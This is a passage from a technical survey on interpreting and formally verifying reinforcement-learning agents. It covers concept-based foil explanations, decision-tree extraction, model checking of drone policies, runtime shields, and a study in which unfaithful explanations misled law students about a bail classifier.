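ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Olah repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a special feature, absent from the original model, that detects this input and produces a memorised answer. Training penalises active features, so it favours using this one feature over using three. The special feature disappeared when training also penalised the transcoder for responding differently from the original model to small changes in the input. Olah presents this as a preliminary result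 in a toy problem.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a clearer case, because its transcoder was trained on every possible input. The original network takes four yes-or-no inputs. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks that both are true. According to a longer forum post on the same experiment, the transcoder learned a lookup table that reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without ever using a second-layer feature. An intervention reveals the difference, because cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network, but nothing in the transcoder's version depends on that connection.

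One commenter on the post objected that such a mismatch matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answers for all numbers. The lookup table works for predicting outputs, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the model reasons in steps or has memorised its answers. In real language models the evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true computation. In Gemma 2, a small model from Google, cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the output to the first two layers, while transcoders trained for single layers attributed it about evenly across the layers.

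A feature that exists in the network may have nothing to do with the output under study. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer, but it did change the answer when they asked for the hexadecimal colour code of green. Descriptions of features are a poor substitute for this kind of intervention. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which of several similar-looking features would affect an answer, it scored 0.457 given the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when also given the output tokens and later features that each one influences, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

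### Unnatural inputs, correlated features and coverage

An intervention can create a situation that would never occur. When Sieusahai and Guzdial copied sprite values from one state into another, they may have given the ball a position and speed that were impossible in the rest of the frame. Danesh and colleagues mention the same criticism of earlier work that altered Atari screens. A network has to choose an action even for a nonsensical frame, and that choice may reveal little about how it plays. Anthropic's interventions have this problem too, because Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its original value, and features in their transcoder can't be negative in normal operation.

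Changing the environment avoids this. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle and a Pong game against a stationary opponent are both ordinary situations. But such changes are less precise. For example, moving the coin also leaves an empty space beside the wall, and a tester would have to rule out that the agent responds to that space.

The lamp and the obstruction always appeared together in training, so any test that separates them has to use states that are new to the network. The network's response to those states may be partly an accident of training, so a result for one network may not hold after the hospital retrains it.

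The other difficulty is the number of possible tests. The drone trees use 50 features, so there are 50 single features to change but 1,225 pairs, and redundancy can hide an effect until both features in a pair change. Like a fidelity sample, a set of tests can also miss rare states, where the policy may act for a different reason. Someone also has to think of the feature to change. In Pong, the agent's explanation pointed to the opponent's paddle, and only this led Delfosse and colleagues to discover that the opponent follows the ball. If people who know the rules of Pong had listed the features to test beforehand, they might well have left the opponent out.

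## Explanations from symbolic task models learned by sampling

A planning agent with a written model can explain why it rejected a user's alternative plan, called a foil, by quoting a fact such as "A is blocked". In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues try to produce such explanations for agents whose models people can't read. The user supplies a list of concepts, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the player is on a ladder". The method runs the foil in a simulator of the task, finds the step at which it fails or incurs too large a penalty, and samples nearby states to find which concepts explain the problem. It learns only the part of the symbolic model needed to answer the user.

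### A foil in Montezuma's Revenge

The main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent's plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user proposes two foils: walking left into the skull without jumping, and attacking it. (The original game has no attack. The researchers added it for the example.)

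In the simulator, the first foil fails and the second costs more than the plan. If a foil did at least as well as the plan, the agent could switch to it. A recording of the failure may not show the user why the move was impossible. The method instead generates the explanation that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left, and that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

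A trained classifier detects each concept in the game's internal state. For each of two screens, Sreedharan and colleagues chose ten concepts and collected about 600 positive examples of each and twice as many negative ones. The classifiers averaged 99.72% accuracy. Together, they turn a state $s$ into the set $\phi(s)$ of concepts that are true in it.

A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation of the task if, for every state $s$ in a chosen region and every action $a$,

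$$\hat{T}(\phi(s), a) = \phi(T(s,a)) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{C}(\phi(s), a) = C(s,a).$$

Here $T$ and $C$ give the next state and the cost in the simulator, and $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{C}$ are their symbolic versions. The first equation means that predicting the next concepts from the current ones gives the same result as running the simulator and then applying the classifiers. The symbolic goal is the set of concepts that all goal states in the region share. If the region covers both the plan and the foil, the symbolic model ranks them in the same order as the simulator.

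Such an approximation exists for any finite region with finitely many actions, but the proof uses a separate concept for every state. Nobody could read the resulting model, so the theorem doesn't show that a user's ten concepts are enough.

### How the search finds a missing precondition

The search starts with every concept that is absent from the state where the foil failed, since any of these might be the missing precondition. It then takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil and tries the failed action in the states it reaches. Wherever the action works, the search removes every candidate that is absent there, because an action can't work without its preconditions.

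Suppose four concepts are absent when the player walks into the skull: "no skull on the left", "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "on the middle platform". The search first samples a state in which the player stands on the middle platform without the key. Moving left works, which rules out "on a ladder" and "holding the key". In the next sample, the player is on the lowest level with the skull behind them, and moving left works again. This rules out "on the middle platform" and leaves "no skull on the left".

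If the classifiers make no mistakes, sampling never rules out a real precondition. Other concepts can also remain if no sampled state rules them out. For the hospital robot, "A is clear" and "the lamp is off" were both true whenever it got through corridor A, so both would remain. A single successful trip through the corridor with the lamp on would rule out "the lamp is off", but only if the random walks reach such a state.

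When no candidate is left, the search reports that the vocabulary is too small, but it can miss this problem. A user who lists the lamp but doesn't think of obstructions would get the lamp as the explanation, with no warning.

The method assumes that an action's preconditions must all hold at once. It can handle an either-or condition by treating the whole condition as one new concept, such as "on a ladder or no skull on the left". Ten concepts and their negations allow 59,048 conditions of this form, and each additional candidate might be kept by coincidence. In the experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues added only the negations, which doubled each list of concepts.

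### Explaining a higher cost

If a foil works but costs too much, the explanation uses an abstract cost function. For a set of concepts $K$ and an action $a$, this is the lowest cost of the action in any state where all the concepts in $K$ are true:

$$\hat{C}_{\text{abs}}(K, a) = \min\{\hat{C}(s, a) : K \subseteq s\}$$

In this formula, $s$ is a state of the symbolic model, and each state is a set of concepts. The result is a lower bound on cost. One test game was a version of Sokoban in which pushing a box from a pink cell costs 10 instead of 1, so the explanation is that a push from a pink cell costs at least 10.

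At each step of the foil, the search looks for the single concept that guarantees the highest minimum cost. If these minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the plan, the search stops. Otherwise it allows two concepts per step, then three, until it finds an explanation or runs out of concepts. If it runs out, it again reports that the vocabulary is too small.

The search estimates each minimum from samples. If it misses the states where an action costs least, its estimate will be too high, but if the classifiers are accurate, it can't be too low. Sampling errors therefore exaggerate the cost that the explanation assigns to a concept. They don't affect the finding that the foil as a whole costs more, because the simulator gives both totals directly.

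### How much confidence the samples justify

Even accurate classifiers sometimes miss a concept that is present. In the Montezuma experiments, such errors removed the correct precondition from the list of candidates and left the list empty. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give each candidate a probability, allow for the classifiers' known error rates, and discard a candidate only when its probability falls below 0.01.

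With perfect classifiers and independent samples, a concept that is present in $n$ states where the action works is a precondition with probability

$$\frac{q}{q + p^n(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the probability before sampling and $p$ is the share of all states in which the concept is true. The formula rewards surprising evidence. Starting from $q = 0.5$, a concept that is true in half of all states reaches 0.999 after ten successes. A concept that is true in 99.95% of states reaches only 0.51 after a hundred, because it would almost certainly have been present anyway.

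The search found the correct explanation in every test, but its confidence varied greatly. In the Sokoban games it averaged above 0.99. For one Montezuma foil it was 0.511, which the researchers attribute to a very common concept. They call this the lowest value, but their appendix gives an average of 0.504 for three foils including this one, so the two figures can't describe the same runs. The fourth foil reached 0.86.

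In the hardest case, the search chose correctly because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples, even though the probability was only slightly above 0.5. The researchers intend the system to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold, but at a threshold of 0.9 it would have withheld all four correct Montezuma explanations.

The perfect record also depends on who wrote the vocabulary. For Montezuma, the researchers chose concepts that covered the points where their foils failed, so the vocabulary was certain to include the right ones. The Sokoban tests were more realistic because students supplied the concepts. Six students who had played a version with a switch named 25 concepts, and seven who had played a version with pink cells named 38. The researchers used 18 of the first group's concepts and 32 of the second's. In both versions, the students' concepts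 included the one the explanation needed.

The confidence calculation assumes that a concept that isn't a precondition for an action is equally common in states where the action works and in states generally. It also assumes that a concept that doesn't affect an action's cost is equally common with low-cost and high-cost actions. In the Sokoban experiments, the largest deviation from the first assumption was 1.8 percentage points, and the largest from the second was about 11. But for the pink-cell game, the researchers left out concepts closely correlated with standing on a pink cell, which are the most likely to violate the second assumption.

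To simplify the experiments, they also treated concepts as independent of each other, although they acknowledge that many of the students' concepts described the same thing. This assumption can produce high confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose corridor A is clear half the time, and the lamp is off exactly when A is clear. After ten successful trips, "A is clear" and "the lamp is off" both reach 0.999. The general version of the formula avoids this by using the probability of each concept given the others. Each of these two concepts is certain given the other, so neither would rise above its starting value, and the system would correctly report that it can't tell them apart.

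### What the user studies measured

In the first study, participants saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For foils that failed, the concept-based explanation included the missing precondition, while the other gave only the failed action and where it failed. Nineteen of 20 participants preferred the concept-based explanation. They rated their chosen explanations 3.5 out of 5 for completeness on average, and the few who left comments generally wanted more information about the model.

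For foils that cost too much, participants compared the concept-based explanation with a list of the exact cost of each action. Sreedharan and colleagues report in their main table that 16 of 20 participants preferred the concept-based explanation, but they give the number as 14 in the appendix. A majority of 16 would be statistically significant, but 14 would not. The published p-value of 0.03 doesn't match an exact binomial test on either number.

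In the second study, participants played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they tried an impossible action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map, an image highlighting the parts of the screen to which a trained network is most sensitive. The highlighted area included the switch. The 23 players who read the missing precondition finished in an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the 25 who saw maps.

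This is good evidence that naming a precondition helps people learn a game. The difference in times is less surprising than it looks, because one group was told that the switch had to be on, while the other had to work this out from a highlighted area. The participants also played the game themselves and never had to judge an agent. Neither study tested whether explanations help people notice that an agent is faulty or make them trust it too much.

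### An explanation that doesn't depend on the policy

The search for a missing precondition uses the failed action, the state in which it failed, the simulator and the concepts. The search for costs also uses the foil and the total cost of the agent's plan. Neither search uses information about how the agent chose its plan. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers produced both the plan and the foil by playing the game themselves, so no agent had chosen the plan. A careful planner and a network that chose actions at random would receive the same explanation if they produced the same plan.

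Sreedharan and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming that the agent's decision-making is sound for its model. An agent that searches the simulator for the optimal plan satisfies this assumption, but a network trained by trial and error might not. The researchers recognise that without soundness an explanation could lead to "undeserved trust", and that someone would need to test separately whether the agent conforms to the model.

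A network might have learned to jump at a certain spot on the lowest level, where the skull always was in training. The explanation "moving left requires that there is no skull on the left" would be true of the game but would not explain why the network jumps there. If someone moved the skull a few steps to the right, the network might walk into it and then jump at the old spot.

The researchers mention a more modest use that doesn't require soundness, which is to explain only why one plan is better than another, however the agent arrived at it. This provides some evidence about whether the policy is correct, because the plan has beaten a specific alternative in the simulator. But it covers only the foils that users think of, unlike a complete explanation in model reconciliation. A flaw in the simulator would affect both the comparison and the explanation.

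### Concepts that confirm what the user believes

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that, because users supply the concepts, explanations could easily "feed into the user's confirmation biases about the task". A user who lists only concepts about the ball in Pong will receive explanations about the ball, even if the agent follows the opponent's paddle.

The confidence measure partly addresses this problem by rejecting concepts that the samples contradict, but it can't suggest a concept that nobody listed. The researchers propose building shared databases of concepts for each type of task, or using saliency maps to show users where their vocabulary may have gaps. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of the work with algorithms that favour concepts which distinguish between states. This makes the choice less dependent on one person's expectations,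 but the algorithms can't select a relevant concept that isn't among the candidates.

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) addresses cases where users' vocabulary can't directly express what an agent can do. The method combines recordings of the agent with queries to it, and in tests it worked for agents that followed unreadable deterministic policies. Its descriptions therefore depend on the agent's responses as well as the rules of the task. They cover what the agent can do but don't explain why it chooses to do it.

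### Models fitted to the agent's experience

Other researchers have built explanatory models from the experiences an agent collects in training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph whose arrows show which variables influence others when the agent takes a given action. A person draws the graph, and the method learns only the equations for the size of each influence. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the graph's final variables are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks, the explanation is that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

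The person who drew the graph chose the goal in this explanation. For CoinRun, that person would probably have chosen the coin, even if the agent was heading somewhere else.

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy. The best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II but only 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model couldn't handle well. A wrong prediction could mean that the model misrepresents the task or that the agent acts badly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

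They also asked 120 people to predict what the StarCraft agent would do next. Participants who had seen causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who had seen none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. The explanations didn't significantly increase trust.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from recordings of a policy. They too rely on people to define the terms in the rules. Their activation rate measures how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour. Scoring each action separately can reveal poor agreement on a rare action such as emergency braking, but the score still measures fidelity.

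Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to preserve information that the policy discards during training. Alongside the policy they train influence predictors, one for each source of reward or penalty. A predictor for source $c$ learns from the agent's experience by the rule

$$U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

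where $r^c$ is the reward from that source alone. To answer a foil, the method simulates the agent's route and the user's route and compares the predictors' values along them. The result might be that the user's route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

Each predictor takes a separate maximum over next actions, whereas the belief maps of Yau, Russell and Hadfield divide the policy's own calculation into parts. For a danger, a predictor therefore estimates how much penalty an agent could incur by seeking it out. If a policy always passes the stairs safely, its expected penalty from them is zero, yet the predictor's value beside the stairs would be high. In a simple grid world, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5 per step while the policy used 0.99, so a reward on the tenth step kept 91% of its value for the policy but only 0.2% for the predictors.

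Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness by choosing the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence. That action matched the policy's 72% of the time in the grid world, and a classifier trained on the predictors' values reached 76%. In critical states, where at least one predictor exceeded 0.1, agreement was 83%. These states made up at least 20% of the environment. With higher thresholds, agreement rose above 90%.

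These figures measure fidelity, and they aren't high. The predictors determine which states count as critical, so those states might omit a danger the predictors failed to learn about. The researchers attribute the weaker agreement elsewhere to states that the agent seldom visited in training. The predictors' short horizon may be another cause.

In the more complex game Crafter, the predictors' combined values differed from the policy's by only 3.13% on average over nine runs. This comparison used states on the agent's own route. It doesn't show whether the predictors and the policy would choose the same actions, or whether their values would be similar on the route that a user proposes as a foil.

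The explanations helped people predict the agent in the grid world. Among 81 participants, 86% of those who received explanations predicted both test routes correctly, compared with 55% of those who received none. The group that saw Q-values reached 67%, but the difference between this group and the explanation group was not statistically significant.

A later study from the same group, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing whether people can diagnose a faulty agent. Its agent learns a predictive model of its environment and trains its policy on that model's predictions. The researchers added a reverse model, which takes an action and its result and generates an image of the state that would have come before. If the user expected the agent to pick up a cup, the image is meant to show what the kitchen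 would have had to look like for the agent to do so.

The researchers trained agents to make coffee in an unchanging environment, then made them fail by removing, moving or blocking objects. The 37 participants who saw images generated as explanations identified the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the 33 who saw only the video and snapshots. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The participants who saw the explanations also reported more trust, although the researchers had deliberately made the agents brittle.

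The reverse model learns from the same experience as the policy but is a separate network, so its images show the policy's real requirements only if the policy would act as expected in those states. One could check this directly by giving the policy each generated state and seeing whether it chooses the user's action. The participants also knew from the start that the agent had failed and only had to find out why, whereas someone deciding whether to use an agent has to notice the fault first.

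## Proving safety of the surrogate while running the network

Formal verification can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. An algorithm proves that a model satisfies a stated property in every case, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. This is usually much easier for a decision tree than for a neural network, so researchers sometimes distil a network into a tree and verify the tree. The proof applies to the robot only if the tree, rather than the network, chooses the robot's actions.

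### Proofs about extracted trees

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER, the weighted variant of DAgger, to produce trees small enough to verify. The weight of a recorded state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose a drone close to another can expect 10 points if it turns away and −90 if it takes the worst action. The weight is 100. In open space, where the worst action loses only 1 point, the weight is 1. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so it is 100 times as likely to draw the state near the other drone.

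In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also measured how long it takes to find the smallest change to a state that would alter the action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states, and the verifier had not finished after an hour for a fifth state. Their theoretical guarantee on return requires a type of loss function that trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic.

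They also made a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom where there is no paddle. A network played this game perfectly in 50 test runs, and so did the 31-node tree they extracted from it. They then combined the game's rules, the tree and the claim that the player never loses into one large formula, and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make such a claim false. Z3 found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle, moving back and forth, may miss it. After they either added one test at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, Z3 proved that the player never loses.

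The original network didn't have the fault that verification found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues note that they have no way of knowing whether the network has others. The proof for the repaired tree didn't reduce this uncertainty. This doesn't matter if the tree plays the game instead of the network, which was the purpose of VIPER.

Even when the tree itself runs, the proof covers only the model of the physics and the number of steps the researchers chose. For a tree that balances a pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues proved safety for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 VIPER trees for the standard version of this task and tried to verify them for 200 steps. They could not prove any of the trees safe, and they found actual episodes in which 20 of them failed. One tree with an almost perfect return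 failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a start, and a ten-step proof also missed the problem.

### Verified trees, flying networks

Farooq and Iqbal verify trees but use the networks to control the drones. They translate each tree, with its roughly 1,800 internal nodes, into the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Given a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state, PRISM calculates how likely a specified event is. The translation uses only whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

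At each leaf, the chain takes the tree's action most of the time (94% on average across leaves) and a random other action otherwise, because a leaf can contain examples with different actions. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check the 10 possible pairs separately. They represent the remaining drones by average behaviour estimated from another 1,000 episodes. The sum of the pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the collision probability for the whole team, provided each pair's probability is right.

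PRISM found that the model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The model failed the other two properties, which concerned capturing all three targets in time and dividing roles among the drones.

The horizon bound only limits the collision probability to 4.2, which is above 1, so it is too weak to show that the safety result also holds for the networks. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties.

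| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks, simulated | Difference (points) | Printed 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
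| All targets captured in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

For the three safety properties in this comparison, the model and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal say these differences are all within the 95% confidence intervals, but every difference in the table is larger than its printed margin, though only slightly for collisions. The networks therefore behave measurably differently from the model. They did better than the model on all six properties, so its predictions were conservative, but the method doesn't ensure that this will hold for another set of networks.

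### What the tree adds to the simulations

The simulations are evidence about the networks themselves. They put the collision rate at 0.2%, give or take 0.09 percentage points, well below the 1% limit. This argument would be just as strong without the tree. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones. Verifying the tree doesn't remove this dependence, because the evidence that the networks resemble the tree also comes from samples.

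A model checker can calculate the probability of an event too rare to appear in 10,000 episodes, and it can repeat the calculation for other starting positions without training a new tree. Both abilities help in deciding where to test the networks. But the tree is least reliable as a guide to the networks in rare states, because it was trained on few or no examples of them.

Crowded starts may be a problem too. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within radio range. Only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, which they think explains why the safety results match so well. But the trees disagree with the networks about 4.2 times per drone in a full episode, so each drone still averages about 0.3 disagreements within two cells of another. A disagreement further away can also put two drones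 on a collision course.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracted subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves, and they use the full trees for verification in PRISM. An auditor could therefore approve a network after reading a dozen nodes and seeing a verification result for a Markov chain based on 1,800 nodes.

### An error in the error estimate

Farooq and Iqbal's error bound doesn't support their claim that the collision probability stays below 1%. For a team of seven drones, which has 21 pairs, PRISM's results add up to a collision probability of 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal put the error from estimating the other drones' behaviour at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the total could be off by 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. They say this still leaves it "well below the 1% safety threshold", but it could be as high as 2.09%. The same calculation for five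 drones gives 0.3% + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, which is also above the threshold.

The real error may be much smaller. Farooq and Iqbal got the figure of 0.08 by halving the data for these estimates, and it seems to be the change in the collision probability for the whole team. If so, they had no reason to multiply it by the number of pairs. But a single test like this shows how sensitive the result is to the amount of data and doesn't establish a worst case.

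Farooq and Iqbal say plainly that they don't claim provably conservative bounds, even for the random starting positions that their results cover.

Farooq and Iqbal propose interval models to get conservative bounds. An interval model gives a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, and the model checker calculates the worst result that the ranges allow. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8% and to take two to three times as long, but they leave it as future work.

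The 0.8% looks optimistic. It depends on 99% confidence intervals being 0.03 to 0.05 wide, with a median of 87 samples per type of situation. The paper's stated method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a width of at least 0.059 for 87 samples, even if the action never occurred in them.

Wider intervals would correct for having few samples, but the result still wouldn't be a proof about the networks. Each type of situation combines many states, including every position in a block of 25 grid cells. The interval bounds how often a drone takes an action on average across these states. A deterministic network that flies towards its neighbour in 4% of these states will do so every time it is in one of them.

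### Running the tree

If the trees flew the drones, the proof would apply to the system, at least as far as PRISM's model matches the trees. But trees often get a lower return than networks, as they did with the simulated robots. For the drones, the model predicts that the trees would capture all the targets in 43.8% of episodes, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve a tree. They start with trees from SYMPOL, which trains them directly, so there is no network to copy. Their verifier puts all the starting states in a box and cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so the tree takes a single action within each piece. It then calculates where each piece could be one step later, rounding outwards, and repeats. If no piece ever touches an unsafe state, the tree is certainly safe. If one does, the rounding may have caused a false alarm. The method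 traces such a piece back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes there.

On the pole-balancing task, this raised the average number of steps König and colleagues could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. But the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, so they could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps. Results were better on the continuous version of Mountain Car, where 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Ordinary further training, with the same checks after each round, succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the gain came from training the trees for longer. All these proofs assume known dynamics with no randomness.

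### Letting a verified program override the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, run the network together with its surrogate, which is a program. They point out that a safety proof for a program "does not automatically lift" to the network it approximates, so they let the program overrule the network, which is known as shielding.

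For a network that keeps a pendulum upright, their search found the program

$$\text{force} = -12.05 \times \text{angle} - 5.87 \times \text{angular velocity}.$$

A solver then looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program is in control. If the solver can't find one that covers all the starting states, the search adds another formula for those that remain. A stricter version of the pendulum task needed three formulas.

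At every step, the shield predicts the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the system takes that action. Otherwise the program chooses the action, and the proof guarantees that the next state will be inside the invariant. The system starts inside the invariant and no permitted action takes it out, so it never becomes unsafe.

This argument does not depend on fidelity. A program that copied the network badly might override it more often, but the system would be just as safe. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limits to 30 degrees, the network alone broke them 41 times in 1,000 runs. With the shield, it never broke them, and the program overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions. Across 15 simulated control systems, the networks alone failed in eight, and the shields prevented every failure.

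| System | Failures of the network alone, 1,000 runs | Overrides by the program | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
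| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

In every system, the program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network, so keeping the network improved performance. The shield increased computing time by 2% to 21%. In the oscillator task, only 74% of its overrides prevented an unsafe decision, and the rest were unnecessary. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) continues this work and aims for shields that run faster and restrict the network less.

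A shield has to predict the next state, so it depends on a correct model of the environment. König and colleagues add that the shield must stay in place for as long as the system operates. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete tasks. Zhu's systems go somewhat beyond this, since they are continuous and have up to 18 variables, but they are still simulations with known equations.

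Shielding makes the system safe without explaining the network. For the 414 overrides, the program gives the exact rule behind each action. The network made the other 4,999,586 decisions, which the program describes only approximately.

### Checking the network itself

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) checks the trained network directly, without a surrogate. The tool starts from the initial state, computes the network's action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it has a Markov chain of the network's behaviour. A model checker called Storm then calculates the probability of a given event. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Under the trained network, the agent falls into the water with probability 0.18, and it can fall in from only one position.

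Following a single policy also leaves a smaller model to check. For a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model with every possible action has 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop. The chain for the trained network has 29 million transitions, and building and checking it took about 55 minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed even for the chain. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that Storm can reduce computation by exploring only the parts of a chain that matter most for the property.

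This approach needs a formal model of the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends it to policies that choose partly at random, and notes that the approach also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses the tool to explain a policy as well as check its safety. It removes one input at a time, rebuilds the chain and calculates how much the probability of survival changes. Like an intervention test, this changes what the network responds to, but the result covers every state the policy can reach. It measures whether an input affects the outcome, so it would also have detected the Pong agents whose choices made no difference to the score. The survival probabilities apply to the patients in the model, and real patients may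 respond differently.

Other tools check single decisions and need no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. A verifier can prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise. A policy that passes such checks at every step may still reach an unsafe state over a long episode.

Some methods map all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds, but its result was less certain and covered only 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%.

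The drone networks are difficult for all of these tools. Farooq and Iqbal chose trees because COOL-MC handles only single agents, and their drones exchange messages. They also trained the networks with a recurrent algorithm, which normally produces policies with memory. Marzari and colleagues list both recurrent and multi-agent policies as open problems for verification. For real flights, Farooq and Iqbal recommend verifying the trees beforehand and monitoring the drones at runtime.

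## Experiments on whether people are wrongly reassured

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested false reassurance directly by comparing how people judged a model after reading an explanation with how others judged it after reading the model itself. The model was a classifier for advising judges on bail, which labelled defendants as risky or not risky. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and asked which of 37 features such a model should use or ignore. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

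The classifier did the opposite on both counts. It was itself a short set of rules, so Lakkaraju and Bastani could show it to some participants as a baseline. In the main experiment, 41 of the students read either the classifier or one of three explanations of it, then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the participant read | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
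|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

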